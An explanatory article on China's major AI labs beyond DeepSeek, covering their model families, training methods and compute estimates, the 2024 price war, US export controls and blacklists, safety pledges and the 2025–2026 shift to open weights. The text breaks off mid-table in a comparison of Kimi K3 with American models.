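# China's leading AI labs beyond DeepSeek: Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and others

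## The companies and their first models, to the end of 2024

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Outside China, the best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Eight other Chinese companies build general-purpose models to compete with the strongest American ones: Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI. By the end of 2024, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and 01.AI had released large models for anyone to download, while ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax had not made their main models downloadable.

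Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent are among China's largest technology firms, and they fund their models with revenue from shopping, advertising, games and cloud computing. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups funded by investors. Alibaba invested in all four while its own models competed with theirs. The Chinese press groups these start-ups with Baichuan and StepFun as the "six AI tigers".

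| Company | Founded | Money behind the models | Model family | First notable release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1999, Hangzhou | Online retail, cloud computing | Qwen | Open Qwen weights, August 2023 |
| ByteDance | 2012, Beijing | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok | Doubao, from the Seed research team | Doubao chatbot, August 2023 |
| Baidu | 2000, Beijing | Search advertising | Ernie | Ernie Bot, March 2023 |
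| Tencent | 1998, Shenzhen | Games, the WeChat app | Hunyuan | Hunyuan, September 2023 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai since 2025) | 2019, Beijing, by Tang Jie and Li Juanzi | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi and others | GLM | GLM-130B, 2022 |
| Moonshot | 2023, Beijing, by Yang Zhilin | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan | Kimi | Kimi chatbot, October 2023 |
| MiniMax | 2021, Shanghai, by Yan Junjie | Alibaba, Tencent | abab, later MiniMax | abab 6, January 2024 |
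| 01.AI | 2023, Beijing, by Kai-Fu Lee | Alibaba's cloud unit, Xiaomi | Yi | Yi-34B, November 2023 |

### How the models work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes both stages for Alibaba's first models. The team pre-trained them on up to 3 trillion tokens, then trained them on examples of good answers. Finally, it built a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and used its scores to train the chatbot to give such answers.

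Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes contentious when the outputs come from a competitor's model.

An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into parts called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, those used for a given token, largely determine how much computation each token takes.

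Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", but they usually release the weights without the training data. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of openness in AI, lists the weights of 01.AI's Yi as shared and its training data as undocumented.

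### Zhipu before ChatGPT, and the chip controls

Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and had a large model before ChatGPT existed. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a dense model of 130 billion parameters that Tsinghua and Zhipu trained on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English, between May and July 2022. The team hid stretches of text and trained the model to restore them using the words on both sides, whereas OpenAI's GPT models learn by continuing a text from left to right.

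Much of the paper describes the more than 30 trial runs that failed. The team found that a collapse usually followed a sudden jump in the training signal to the model's first layer, where tokens become numbers. Shrinking that signal to a tenth removed most of the jumps. The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server, and a compressed version ran on four gaming graphics cards. In the team's own 2022 tests, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many English tasks. On Chinese tasks, it beat Baidu's Ernie Titan, then the largest Chinese model at 260 billion parameters. The team published the weights, code and training logs.

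The team had trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips. On 7 October 2022 the US government blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly to stay under the limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the limit around computing performance, which cut off the A800 and H800 too. Their replacement, the H20, had roughly 15% of the H100's computing speed on paper but plenty of memory, which suited it better to running models than to training them. Some companies had expected the restrictions and stocked up on chips. Kai-Fu Lee said that 01.AI had overdrawn its bank account to do so, The Decoder reported. Chinese firms could also rent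 computing power from third parties, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists among the options that stayed open to them.

### 2023: Ernie Bot, Qwen and the quarrel over Yi

Baidu was the first of the big firms to respond to ChatGPT. It launched Ernie Bot for invited testers on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August. By November 2024 the company claimed some 430 million users, according to Fortune (2025). Not all of them were necessarily regular users. ByteDance released its Doubao chatbot five months after Ernie Bot, and by May 2024 Doubao had more monthly users on iPhones than Ernie Bot, according to Sensor Tower data cited in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024).

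Alibaba launched a chatbot in April 2023. Unlike Baidu, it also published model weights, releasing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in August and a 14-billion-parameter one in September. Bai and colleagues started from the published design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and changed details. On MMLU, a broad English-language exam for models, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.3, against 69.8 for a Llama 2 model five times its size. On C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese, it scored 72.1 against the Llama 2 model's 50.1. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that it still trailed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

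Borrowing Llama's design caused 01.AI a great deal of trouble, though it had caused Alibaba none. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, began assembling 01.AI in March 2023, and by November investors valued it at $1 billion. On 6 November it released Yi-34B. A developer posting as ehartford on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, soon pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except that two tensors (blocks of parameters) had been renamed. He asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names because programmers had written many tools that relied on them, and Yi would not run with those tools.

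The Chinese press took it as proof of copying. TechNode (2023) reported that 01.AI told Chinese outlets Yi drew on top public results in the industry. The company's open-source director, Richard Lin, apologised for an oversight and promised to restore the names. He said the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company also denied wanting to hide the model's source, in a statement to the South China Morning Post for *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. On Hugging Face, some users argued that Meta's licence covered Llama's code as well as its weights, so Yi owed Meta certain rights. A Hugging Face developer replied that the licence did not cover the site's own version of the code.

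In February 2024 the *New York Times* revived the story as evidence that Chinese AI depends on American technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a convincing rebuttal. Nearly all language models share the same building blocks. Most of Llama's came from other people's papers, and one of them, its method of tracking word order, came from a Chinese company. Models differ mainly in their training data, which Meta had not disclosed. Nobody in the dispute showed that Yi contained Llama's trained weights.

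*Yi* (2024), written by 01.AI's engineers, states plainly that their code builds on Llama's. They put their effort into filtering 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and checking fewer than 10,000 example conversations one by one. They chose 34 billion parameters because a compressed model of that size fits on a single gaming graphics card. In their tests it roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was then a year old. 01.AI therefore did train its own model, though it was careless about attribution.

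Moonshot instead tried to stand out by handling long inputs. Its Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023, could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, the length of a novel, and in March 2024 the company began testing a version for 2 million. Long inputs are expensive to process because the model has to hold working data in memory for every token it has read. Kimi's popularity added to the load. The service could not keep up with traffic that spring, and in May Moonshot began letting users pay "tips" for priority.

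### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek started the price cuts on 6 May 2024, when it released DeepSeek V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion total parameters, at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for Ernie 4.0. Within about two weeks most of the market had cut its prices, according to figures in KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

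| Date in May 2024 | Model | Before (yuan per million tokens) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | First published price | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |
| No cut | 01.AI Yi-Large | 20 | 20 |

The headline numbers overstate the price cuts a little. The prices quoted for Doubao Pro and Qwen-Long were for input, and output cost more. Mo and Baptista pointed out in *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* that the Ernie models Baidu made free for business users were light ones launched only in March. Even so, an Alibaba customer with long documents to process now paid a fortieth of the previous day's price.

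Cheap models made sense for companies with a cloud business. KrASIA describes the model as a storefront that attracts customers who buy tokens and then also rent servers and storage. Start-ups had only their models to sell. Zhipu cut its prices early and used investors' money to cover the difference. Lee said on the day of Alibaba's cut that 01.AI would not take part, and the company kept Yi-Large at 20 yuan. It gave up training the largest models in 2025.

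### Robin Li against open weights

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, argued in April 2024 that giving away a large model was a mistake. Outside programmers can fix open software for everyone's benefit, he said, but they cannot retrain a large model, so its owner gets no such help. He expected open models to fall further and further behind because closed models earn money that their owners can spend on chips and researchers. Customers who wanted a small, cheap model, he argued, would do better with one that Baidu had distilled from its flagship.

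Alibaba, by contrast, released open weights for its Qwen2 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen team's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (July 2024) gave "community innovation and accessibility" as the reason. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since it rents out the servers on which many customers run such models. It kept its Qwen-Max models closed.

Li was right that nobody outside Baidu could retrain Ernie. But outsiders do other useful work on open models, and the dispute over Yi began because developers wanted to connect it to tools they had already built for free. The forecast that open models would fall behind also proved mostly wrong, and Li dropped the policy of keeping Ernie closed in 2025.

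In November 2024, Tencent published Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2024). One shared expert processes every token, and a router also sends each token to one of 16 specialized experts. During training, the router can assign a specialized expert more tokens than it has capacity for. The usual remedy is to drop the excess tokens, but Tencent sent them at random to other specialized experts with spare capacity.

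The team chose the model's size by training small versions, with 10 million to 1 billion active parameters, and extrapolating from the results. They estimated that the best use of their compute would be about 58 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens, and settled on 52 billion and 7 trillion. Nearly 1.5 trillion of those tokens were synthetic. Specialised models generated the answers, and another model filtered out bad ones.

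In Tencent's own tests, Hunyuan-Large was comparable to Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. By the team's formula, training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta had reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, so Tencent was claiming similar performance with roughly a tenth of the compute. Company benchmarks can be unreliable, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American lab Anthropic, also judged the model "by some measures" world class that month. Tencent did not release the weights of a larger model, with around a trillion parameters, that it used for its Yuanbao chatbot.

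### Safety commitments

Since August 2023, Chinese developers have been legally required to register public chatbots with the government, which tests them before release, mainly for forbidden content and discrimination. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. In 2024, some companies also made voluntary promises about more extreme dangers.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Eight months later the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company.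 MiniMax and 01.AI joined the signatories in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported.

In December 2024, seven of the eight companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance, through its cloud unit Volcano Engine. The other ten signatories were DeepSeek, Huawei, Ant, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot did not sign, although in June its chief executive had spoken publicly about a model "possessing its own intentions".

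The signatories promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about limitations, and research frontier risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the wording close enough to the Seoul commitments to suggest that they directly inspired it. The Chinese text goes further on data security and has a line on open-source releases, but it lacks the Seoul promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold, and it sets no deadlines. Singer still expected it to matter, because the alliance works under the industry ministry and its earlier pledges had foreshadowed Chinese regulation.

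## 2025: Zhipu on the US Entity List, and the turn to open weights

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2025) has eleven new Chinese entries, ten of which are for Zhipu: the parent company in Beijing and nine related firms there and in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Officials review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise.

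The department said in one sentence that the ten firms "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no military customer, contract or project. It was a little more specific about the eleventh firm, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan, which it accused of helping to develop lithography, the technique for printing circuits on chips, for advanced Chinese factories. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The department did not publish those facts for Zhipu.

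A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep Zhipu on the list.

Nvidia's best chips were already off limits to every Chinese company, so the listing mattered mostly for less advanced goods. In January 2025 other Chinese firms could still buy Nvidia's H20 without a licence, but Zhipu no longer could. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu, so an American company may still download GLM, modify it and build products on it, as long as it sends Zhipu no controlled technology in return. US export rules also exempt most published information, so Zhipu's engineers can still read American papers and use American open-source code.

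The listing applies only to the ten named firms. In September 2025 the department issued a rule that would have extended such controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it in November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

Zhipu replied on WeChat that the decision had no factual basis. It said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) instead predicted harm to business confidence and to the company's work with foreigners. In the short run, Zhipu's forecast was more accurate. It released a much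 stronger model that July, when its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that it had enough computing power for the time being. It has since sold shares in Hong Kong and turned to Chinese chips. It is unclear how much further Zhipu would have got with free access to American hardware.

Congress returned to the accusation in November 2026, in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). One annex is titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", referring to the cyber branch of China's military, the People's Liberation Army. The annex fills less than a page, but its title alone is more specific than anything in the 2025 notice. The report also has a classified annex.

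### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which restricts Defense Department purchases but not exports. Since 30 June 2026 the department has generally been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). From 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties either.

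Three of the eight companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Tencent in 2025, and Tencent has been seeking its removal, Fortune (2026) reported. Alibaba and Baidu were added in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only brief grounds. The Pentagon calls Tencent "indirectly affiliated" with the People's Liberation Army. It says that Alibaba and Baidu are indirectly tied to the agency that oversees state-owned companies, and that their affiliation with the industry ministry makes them contributors to China's defence industry. Affiliation with that ministry is a weak basis for calling a company military, since the ministry also oversees much of China's civilian technology industry.

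Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June. On 26 October it won a preliminary injunction on a side issue (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). US law bars Pentagon contractors from hiring lobbyists who also work for listed companies, and Alibaba had dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the designation. The judge ordered the government not to enforce that ban over lobbyists who work for Alibaba. Alibaba stays on the list while its main case continues.

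Zhipu appears to be the only one of the eight labs on the Entity List. It is not on the Pentagon's June 2026 list, and neither are ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Why most of the companies published weights

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering and came close to the best American models. By the end of July, Alibaba, MiniMax, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu had all released large open-weight models too. R1 cannot explain every case, because Alibaba and Zhipu had published weights for years and MiniMax released its first large open model about a week before R1.

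Baidu made the clearest reversal. Robin Li had argued in 2024 that giving away a large model was a mistake. In February 2025 he told investors DeepSeek had shown that publishing the best models gets more people to try them. Baidu promised that month to open Ernie 4.5, and on 30 June it released ten versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The largest has 424 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active, and handles both images and text. It sends image tokens and text tokens to separate groups of experts, and a third group processes both. Baidu kept X1, its reasoning model, closed.

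Companies had good commercial reasons to follow. Once a strong model is free, a closed model of similar quality is hard to sell, particularly for a company that few people outside China have heard of. Foreign customers who would never send their data to a Chinese server can run an open model on their own servers. Open weights also suited Alibaba's cloud business, and outsiders have built a great deal on Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family there.

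Moonshot had no cloud business to promote with open weights. Justin Wong, one of its engineers, wrote after the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025 that the first reason for publishing the weights was reputation, because a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. He added that outside programmers had produced compressed versions and a version for Apple computers within a day, which Moonshot's small team could not have done so fast. He also argued that publishing weights keeps a company honest, since anyone can check whether the model does what its makers claim.

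Releasing a model's weights lets other companies host it and undercut its maker. Moonshot's licence for K2 places few conditions on them, though a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to display the name "Kimi K2". Other labs protected their revenue by keeping some models closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max. ByteDance, which has the popular Doubao app and its own cloud business, released a 36-billion-parameter model in August but not the main Doubao models.

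Some American officials see government strategy behind the turn to open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues more cautiously that China's government wants AI used across the whole economy, and that free models serve this aim because any factory or hospital can adapt them. Use in factories and robotics also produces data that improves the models. The government subsidises customers' access to models, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to a shortage of chips.

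The subsidies don't explain why companies published weights, since cheap electricity helps a closed model as much as an open one. The government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy came out in August 2025, after the five companies had published their models. Li publicly opposed open weights for a year, and ByteDance still kept its best models closed, which would be odd if the government had ordered companies to publish. More likely, the companies acted for their own reasons and the government was pleased with the result.

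In January 2025, as other Chinese labs were turning to open weights, Kai-Fu Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 01.AI would stop pursuing very large models because only big technology companies could afford to keep training them. The company planned to build smaller, cheaper models and sell applications. Some of its pre-training and infrastructure staff moved to Alibaba, and the two companies set up a joint laboratory. By March, 01.AI was selling businesses a platform built around DeepSeek's models. Open weights had made this change easier, since a company could now sell AI products without first training a large model.

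### Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1

Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) covers eight models, from a dense one with 0.6 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Each expert layer of the largest model has 128 experts, and the router picks eight for each token. The team trained the models on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as for the previous generation, in 119 languages and dialects. To get enough text, the team used older Qwen models to extract it from PDF files and to write textbooks, questions and code.

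Qwen3 could either answer at once or reason first, and users could cap the number of tokens it used for reasoning. The team taught it to reason partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This training used only 3,995 problems, all with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

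For smaller models, the team found that distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and gave better results. In distillation, the small model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a larger Qwen3 model. Distilling the 8-billion-parameter version took 1,800 chip-hours and gave an AIME score of 74.4, compared with 17,920 chip-hours and a score of 67.6 for reinforcement learning.

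In July Alibaba stopped combining quick answers and reasoning in one model and released a separate version for each, saying that each was better when trained on its own.

MiniMax was trying to reduce the computation needed for long reasoning. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. MiniMax's "lightning attention" instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so the work grows only in proportion to length. Because the summary loses detail, MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, uses one ordinary attention layer after every seven lightning attention layers.

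The model has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active, and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. The company's *MiniMax-M1* report (June 2025) estimates that the model needs about a quarter of the computation R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens.

MiniMax also changed the reinforcement learning. Standard methods leave a token out of an update if the model's probability of writing it has shifted too far since the response was generated. The team found that this often excluded rare words such as "however" and "wait", which mark changes of direction in a chain of reasoning. Its method, CISPO, keeps all such tokens but limits their weight. In a test on an older Qwen model, CISPO matched a leading rival method in half the training steps.

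The whole reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, and MiniMax put the rental cost at $534,700. That figure is plausible, since it works out to about $2.07 an hour for about 258,000 chip-hours, but it excludes pre-training, which cost far more. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in M2, which it released in October with 230 billion total and 10 billion active parameters. Its engineers had found that at larger scale the more efficient attention design did worse on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

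### Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion total parameters, far more than the other open models of that summer, but only 32 billion are active for each token. In each expert layer, a router picks eight of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The company's *Kimi K2* report (July 2025) describes small-scale tests in which adding experts, with the same number active, kept lowering the model's prediction error for a given amount of compute. However, adding experts also increases the memory the model needs.

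Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. It was running short of good text, so it used a model to rewrite some of that text in different styles. In one test, a model trained once on ten rewordings of a set of texts answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the originals.

An optimiser is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Moonshot used a newer one called Muon, which helps a model learn more from each token than the usual choice, AdamW. But large models trained with Muon tended to become unstable. An attention layer computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score for how much weight to give that earlier token. With Muon, the parameters that produce queries and keys can keep growing, and the scores grow with them. In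 a mid-sized trial the scores passed 1,000, a level at which training can become unstable.

After each update, MuonClip checks the highest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). If it exceeds 100, the optimiser shrinks that head's query and key parameters just enough to bring the score back to 100, and leaves other heads unchanged. For example, if the highest score is 400, MuonClip halves both sets of parameters, which cuts the score to a quarter. In K2's training, the highest scores soon reached 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of the run and then fell on their own. The team reports no sudden jumps in error over all 15.5 trillion tokens, a considerable advance on the many failed runs behind GLM-130B.

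Zhipu's GLM-4.5, published under the permissive MIT licence in late July, has the same 32 billion active parameters as K2 but only 355 billion in total. Zhipu also used Muon, and it controlled the attention scores by rescaling every query and key to a standard size. According to its *GLM-4.5* report (August 2025), the team preferred a deep model to a wide one because deeper models reasoned better in its tests. It built 92 main layers, against K2's 61, and put 160 experts in each expert layer.

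The two companies also disagreed about attention heads. Moonshot gave each layer 64, having found that 128 would lower the error by about 1% at most while adding 83% to the computation for a long input. Zhipu used 96, which didn't improve training error but did improve its model's scores on reasoning tests. Both may have been right, since Moonshot was judging by training error and computation, and Zhipu by test scores.

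After pre-training, Zhipu trained three specialist models, one for reasoning, one for agent tasks such as using software tools, and one for general chat, then distilled them into a single model. Moonshot and Zhipu both aimed at agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, Moonshot reported 65.8% for K2 and Zhipu reported 64.2% for GLM-4.5. Moonshot listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 72.5%.

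### What it took to train Kimi K2

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for pre-training: multiply the active parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6. For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For K2:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

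A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same text, about 31 times as many as K2. It would probably also be a better model, so that ratio overstates K2's advantage in efficiency.

Moonshot trained K2 on H800 chips, each of which can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips sit idle while they receive data or while other chips finish their work. Baidu reported reaching 47% of the maximum for its largest Ernie 4.5 language model. If Moonshot achieved 40%, K2 took about 2.1 million chip-hours, or around six weeks on 2,000 chips. The total would be 2.8 million chip-hours at 30% and 1.7 million at 50%. At MiniMax's rental price, the middle estimate comes to a little over $4 million, excluding salaries, experiments, failed runs and post-training.

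| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, largest open version | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MiniMax-M1, added pre-training only | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 7.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

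K2 has the most parameters but took less compute to train than Qwen3 or GLM-4.5. The MiniMax row covers only the extra text the company used to train an existing model before reinforcement learning. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, that step would have taken about 1.5 million chip-hours, more than five times as many as the reinforcement learning run that cost $534,700.

The rule leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens in long texts. Tencent's more detailed formula for Hunyuan-Large comes to about 9.6 operations where the simple rule has 6, and would put K2 nearer 5 × 10²⁴. By either method, K2's training run was small by American standards. Luong gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in the same month as K2. By these figures, xAI used roughly 100 to 170 times as much compute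 as Moonshot. The Grok figure is an estimate, but only a very large error would close the gap.

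## January to August 2026: stock market listings, Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Zhipu began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, raising about $560 million. MiniMax followed a day later, raising about $620 million. Zhipu badly needed the money, having lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million. The Entity List did not prevent the share sale, because it does not cover investment. Zhipu raised more in July and again in September, and could spend the money on engineers and Chinese chips.

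In February, Zhipu and Alibaba both released large open-weight models. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Alibaba's first Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. The biggest open Qwen3 model was much smaller but used 22 billion. Zhipu kept the MIT licence and Alibaba used Apache 2.0, so anyone may sell access to either model without paying its maker.

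### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion total parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times K2's 32 billion. K3 handles text, images and video, and accepts up to a million tokens at once.

Ordinary attention would need a great deal of computation for such long inputs, so K3 uses it (in a compressed form that DeepSeek invented) in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size table. For each new token, the layer shrinks the old entries slightly, looks up what the table already holds for that token's key, and moves it part of the way towards the new value. For example, if the table holds 3, the new value is 5 and the layer moves it halfway, the entry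 becomes 3 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 4. MiniMax's lightning attention added new values to old ones without this correction, which blurs them together more.

Moonshot uses about one ordinary attention layer for every three efficient ones, a more cautious mix than the one MiniMax had abandoned, which had about one for every seven.

A second change is in how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and by the ninetieth layer the early contributions are hard to pick out. Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier results. Selecting from all 93 layers individually would take too many computing resources, so Moonshot grouped them into eight blocks, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026), a commentator's account of the company's paper.

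K3 also has far more experts than K2. Its router picks 16 of 896 for each token, and two more process every token. Each of the 896 should therefore get about 1.8% of the tokens, but routers tend to send far more to some experts than to others. Moonshot uses the distribution of each expert's router scores to calculate directly how much to raise or lower them to even out the load. Earlier methods adjusted the scores by a fixed amount at each step, so they were slow to respond when the load changed.

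Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a combined gain in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5 times over K2, meaning that K2's methods would need roughly 2.5 times the compute to produce an equally good model. Only Moonshot can check this figure, because it depends on the company's own training experiments.

The rule of six operations per active parameter gives an idea of the compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as K2, pre-training took:

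6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over three times the figure for K2. With twice as much text, it would be 2 × 10²⁵, still only about 4% of the estimate for Grok 4, which was by then a year old.

For post-training, Moonshot built nine specialist models, covering general tasks, agent work and coding, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. Zhipu had done much the same with three specialists for GLM-4.5. In the late stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising the low-level code that runs on the chips.

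### Price and licence

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, with a 90% discount on recently processed input. The full input price is about 21 times what DeepSeek charged for V2 input in May 2024. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that K3, unlike R1, "was not priced as a discount substitute". K3 was still cheaper to use than the best American models. According to the commentator's account of the technical paper, it scored 4 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own coding test, at 38% of the cost.

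K3's licence is much stricter than K2's, under which large commercial users only had to display the model's name. A company that sells access to models now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million a year (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Companies can still run K3 for their own purposes without paying. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud provider exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of their revenue.

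The licence seems to have prevented a price war. When the weights came out, seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Moonshot needed their help because it had so little spare computing power that it paused new subscriptions within 48 hours of the launch. Few customers could run K3 themselves, because the weights fill 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips.

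### How good K3 was

Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Its model card combines its own tests with scores from outside organisations:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
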